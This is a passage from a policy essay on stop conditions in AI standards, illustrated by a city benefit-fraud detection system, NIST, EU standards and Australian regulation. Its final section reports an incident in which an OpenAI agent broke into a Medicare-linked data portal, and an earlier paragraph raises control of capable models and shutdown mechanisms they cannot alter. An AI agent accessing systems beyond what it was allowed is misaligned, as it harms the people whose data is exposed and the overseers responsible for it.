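One of Yoo's own examples is Zillow, an American property company that used an algorithm to find and buy underpriced houses. The pandemic changed the housing market in ways no one could predict from past data, and Zillow ended the programme after losing more than $1 billion. Yoo uses the case to argue for disclosing training data, but it is also a good argument for a stop condition that applies when the world no longer resembles that data. Such a condition matters more for the city, because it would be risking its claimants' money, while Zillow risked its own.

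Standards in other fields already combine coordination with prohibition. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes how the EU's CE mark does both. Differences between national product rules used to limit trade within Europe. Now a product with the mark can circulate freely in the EU, and a product that needs the mark and lacks it may not enter the market. A toy maker can sell throughout the EU after one assessment because the other countries trust the mark, and they would have no reason to trust it if unsafe toys could carry it.

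Yoo describes a standard for automated driving from the engineering association IEEE that could also support both kinds of rule. It covers seven common driving scenarios and lists 23 attributes that a checker can verify by inspection and six that a vehicle can demonstrate only on real roads. A stop condition before launch could use the first 23 attributes, but regulators would need a condition that applies once the cars are driving to cover the other six.

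### Who should choose the acceptable risk

NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance because the acceptable level of risk depends on how a system is used. An error rate of 3 per cent hardly matters in software that suggests films, but it would be dangerous in software that sets insulin doses. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because organisations may spend scarce resources on the wrong problems.

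Software companies took a similar position while NIST was drafting its framework. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, asked NIST to state that a company's executives should make the go/no-go decision on high-risk systems. It also wanted companies to record why they had judged a remaining risk acceptable, and asked NIST to count positive impacts as well as harms. Under these proposals, companies would still decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable.

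In comments on NIST's second draft, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) objected that the people who control a tool are often not the people it puts at risk. The group thought it unrealistic to expect companies under a voluntary framework to forgo profits from a tool they had already invested in. It wanted the people affected by a system to share in the decisions, whereas NIST's draft gave them only a "consultative" role.

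One of its examples closely resembles the city's plan. A system to detect benefit fraud might cost millions to build, millions more to audit, and still more in repayments to people it wrongly denied. Not using it could be cheaper, even if the total paid in benefits went up. The ACLU wanted NIST to treat abandoning a system as a normal outcome and to publish case studies of abandoned systems. It also proposed that organisations publish the conditions that would make them end a project.

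NIST's draft said that development and deployment should stop in some cases where a system presented the "highest" risk, and the ACLU asked how anyone would decide which risks those were. The final version replaces "highest" with "unacceptable", which leaves the same question open.

Context is a good reason to have different limits for different uses, but it doesn't follow that the user should choose them. A medical regulator also understands how insulin is used, and NIST itself tells organisations to follow their sector's criteria where these exist. The city could ask a panel of claimants and taxpayers to set the highest tolerable rate of wrongful flags, and let the benefits office decide how to stay below it. Its members would disagree because their interests differ, but the people at risk would at least have a vote.

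NIST concedes that its framework may not yet be "readily applicable" in contexts where nobody has worked out how to specify a risk tolerance. A standard could add that organisations should not deploy AI in those contexts until they have set one.

### The harm of not deploying

A system that fails a test may still be better than what people use now. In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), a submission on the proposed guardrails, the Productivity Commission, Australia's economic advisory body, argues that comparing AI with a "perfect world" is misleading. It says regulators should compare the expected harm from a system with the expected harm if nobody used it. For a self-driving car, the right comparison is a competent human driver, not a world without road deaths. In remote parts of Australia that are short of medical staff, rejecting a diagnostic tool could leave patients with less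 help.

Suppose the city's caseworkers wrongly flag 4 per cent of honest claimants, the software would wrongly flag 3 per cent, and the city's limit is 2 per cent. The limit rules out the software, so 400 of every 10,000 honest claimants face a false accusation instead of 300.

The city could avoid this by setting the limit against the baseline, which is what would happen without the AI. The rule might require the office to keep the software off unless it wrongly flags a smaller share of honest claimants than the caseworkers do on the same claims. This is still a stop condition, because software with a 5 per cent error rate would stay off, as would software that nobody had compared with the caseworkers. The Productivity Commission wants regulation to reduce harm to "acceptable levels", so its argument is more about where to set the limit than about whether to have one.

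A limit of this kind takes more work to check than a fixed one. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that 3 per cent is lower than 4, at the usual 5 per cent level, the city would need about 4,200 honest claims, each judged by both the caseworkers and the software. (This assumes that the two make their mistakes independently.)

A lower overall error rate can also hide harm to people who would not have been harmed before. In this example, the software makes fewer mistakes overall, but half of them affect a tenth of the claimants.

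| Honest claimants | Wrongly flagged by caseworkers | Wrongly flagged by software |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 born in the country | 360 (4%) | 150 (1.7%) |
| 1,000 born abroad | 40 (4%) | 150 (15%) |
| All 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 300 (3%) |

Claimants born abroad would be nearly four times as likely to face a false accusation as before. The software would pass a test that compared averages but fail one that required no group to be worse off. The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, raised a similar problem about the whole economy. It told the Productivity Commission that a few large companies might get most of the gains from AI, while individuals, governments and smaller firms bore the risks.

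Software can also do more harm than caseworkers despite a lower error rate, because it handles more cases. If caseworkers can check only 1,000 honest claims a month and wrongly flag 4%, they flag 40 people. Software that screens all 10,000 and wrongly flags 3% flags 300, more than seven times as many. Its mistakes may also happen together, because one faulty update can affect every claimant on the same day, while a tired caseworker affects only a few. The city would therefore need to compare the number of people harmed as well as the error rates.

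A bad baseline causes a different problem. If the caseworkers wrongly flagged 20 per cent of honest claimants, software that wrongly flagged 19 per cent would pass a relative limit. About a fifth of honest claimants would be wrongly flagged with or without the software, so the city should stop cutting payments based on flags from either the caseworkers or the software. That requires an absolute limit on the whole process as well as a relative one for the software.

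The Productivity Commission's case is weakest where harm is permanent. The Commission suggests that existing law on negligence or consumer safety may be enough when harms are "reversible and compensable", but the city can't easily undo an eviction the way it can repay a missed benefit.

### Whether a standards body may forbid

Some critics accept that society should forbid certain uses of AI but don't think a standards committee should decide which. This argument matters most in the EU, where harmonised standards have legal effects. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that these standards form part of EU law. It had found in an earlier case that they can be mandatory in practice, because proving compliance any other way takes more time and money.

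The organisations that write these standards are private. Gornet and Maxwell explain that experts can apply to take part through a national standards body, but their employers pay the membership fees. Industry is the largest group of stakeholders at ISO, which matters in Europe because nearly a third of CEN's publications come from ISO. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation, who has long taken part in standards work and called standardisation "market-driven, profit-led".

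Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. The group wanted the European Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts writing the AI standards, but Commission officials had said they held no documents showing them. The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials observe the AI committee and that it can refuse to endorse a finished standard. But it may not interfere in the technical content if the standard matches the law and the drafters followed the required procedure.

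Gornet and Maxwell think no technical standard can certify that a system respects fundamental rights, however open the committee is. Whether a system violates someone's rights depends on the circumstances, and a judge has to decide. In the city's case, a committee could define how to measure the gap in wrongful flags between two districts, but a court would have to decide whether the gap was unlawful discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, likewise concludes in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about rights.

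These are strong reasons to leave categorical bans to legislators. But a standard that allows a use also affects people's rights. If a committee sets no limit on harm, each company that follows its standard sets its own, with even less of a mandate than the committee. The critics usually call for more lawmaking. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC, asks for a system that does not delegate lawmaking.

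Many conditional stops don't raise this problem. Engineers are well placed to judge that 120 test claims are too few to show that a system meets a 1 per cent limit, and they can require a large enough test before anyone claims conformity. The limit is harder for them to justify, because it determines how many honest people the city may wrongly accuse. Legislators or a regulator could set the limit, and the committee could define the test.

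### Whether prohibitions deter useful work

Business groups and economists also worry that restrictions discourage good projects along with bad ones. The *MRC Submission* (2024) from the Menzies Research Centre, an Australian think tank, compared the proposed guardrails to banning fast cars because drivers might speed, when the law could forbid speeding instead. The Productivity Commission argued more mildly that banning a general-purpose technology prevents harm only by also eliminating the benefits.

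These objections apply to banning a technology, not a particular use of it. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work is closer to a speed limit, because the same software remains legal for medical purposes. The comparison with cars is also weak for open-weight models, because nobody can stop people from using them once they are published.

The best measurements of how a comparable law affects business come from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Productivity Commission (2025) collected several of them in its final report on data and digital technology. After the GDPR, European firms cut their data storage by 26 per cent relative to American firms. Venture investment in technology fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States, and the profits of data-intensive firms fell by 1.9 percentage points. Another study found that the number of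 new apps entering the global market halved. A survey found that firms with at least 5,000 employees spent more than $3 million on average to comply, and the burden was proportionally heavier for smaller firms.

Most of this evidence covers only the first years of the GDPR, and firms may have adapted since. Comparisons with the United States may understate the law's effects, since it applied to many American firms too. The studies mostly measure costs, so they can't show whether the gain in privacy was worth it. Some of the fall in data storage may be an intended effect, since the law aims to limit what data firms keep.

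The figures are a serious reason to worry about broad duties that fall on almost every firm. They are weaker evidence against stop conditions, because few firms want to do what a narrow ban forbids. For conditional stops, the strength of the evidence falls between the two. If every small company had to test its software on 4,200 cases before using it, some would give up on useful products. This is another reason to require less proof where the software could do little harm.

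Uncertainty can also deter companies. The Productivity Commission reports an industry association's complaint that unfinished legislation was causing a "wait-and-see" effect on investment. The accounting software company MYOB asked whether the guardrails were still coming and which uses would count as high-risk. Montu, a health company, feared excessive rules but added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". A precise stop condition would answer some of these complaints, because companies can plan around a published limit more easily than a phrase such as "unreasonable risk".

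### Stating the result and leaving the method open

Standards writers already have a way to keep rules from going out of date. ISO and IEC's drafting rules tell committees to state requirements in terms of performance rather than design where possible. For example, a design rule might require a table to have four wooden legs, while a performance rule would require it to carry a certain load without tipping over, so a company could sell one with three steel legs. The Productivity Commission similarly advises governments to regulate outcomes, because rules about a specific technology quickly become obsolete.

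Performance rules suit the enabling view because they leave companies free to invent better methods. But each of these rules also excludes some products. A table that tips over fails the standard, however clever its design. For the city, a rule requiring fraud software to use a simple formula would become outdated if a better method came along. A limit on wrongful flags would apply equally to a formula, a language model or a caseworker with a checklist. The EU's nudification ban likewise forbids a result without specifying a technology.

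The principle works only where somebody can measure the result. Nobody has a reliable test that shows a very capable model will stay under human control, so a performance rule for this would be hard to enforce. A design rule may be better, such as requiring a shutdown mechanism that the model cannot alter. Some procedural rules are also worth keeping for their own sake. For example, a claimant should be able to answer an accusation even if the software is nearly always right.

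### Australia turns back

For general-purpose models, the Productivity Commission advised in 2024 that it was "better to wait and see" and to deal with real risks as they emerged. In a reply to the Commission's 2025 interim report, Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, accepted that this approach can work for traditional technologies and some forms of AI, but thought it failed to account for advanced AI, partly because nobody can be sure how advanced AI's capabilities will develop. This uncertainty also makes the baseline comparison difficult, because regulators can't estimate the expected harm from abilities that nobody has found yet.

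In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September. Waiting for risks to emerge works only if somebody reports them promptly, and no rule required OpenAI to do so. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

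On 10 November Albanese announced legislation and a new regulator for the companies that build the most advanced models. Under the plan, described in Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly report incidents. The regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. One suggests a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models caused.

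These plans are narrower than the guardrails the government dropped in 2025, which would have covered high-risk uses across the economy, and they consist mostly of duties to test, secure and report. None of the three duties Xinhua lists requires a company to withhold a model that does badly in its evaluation, although the threat of prosecution might persuade it to. The government proposed mandatory rules, dropped them and proposed new ones in just over two years, which is unlikely to have given MYOB the clarity it asked for.
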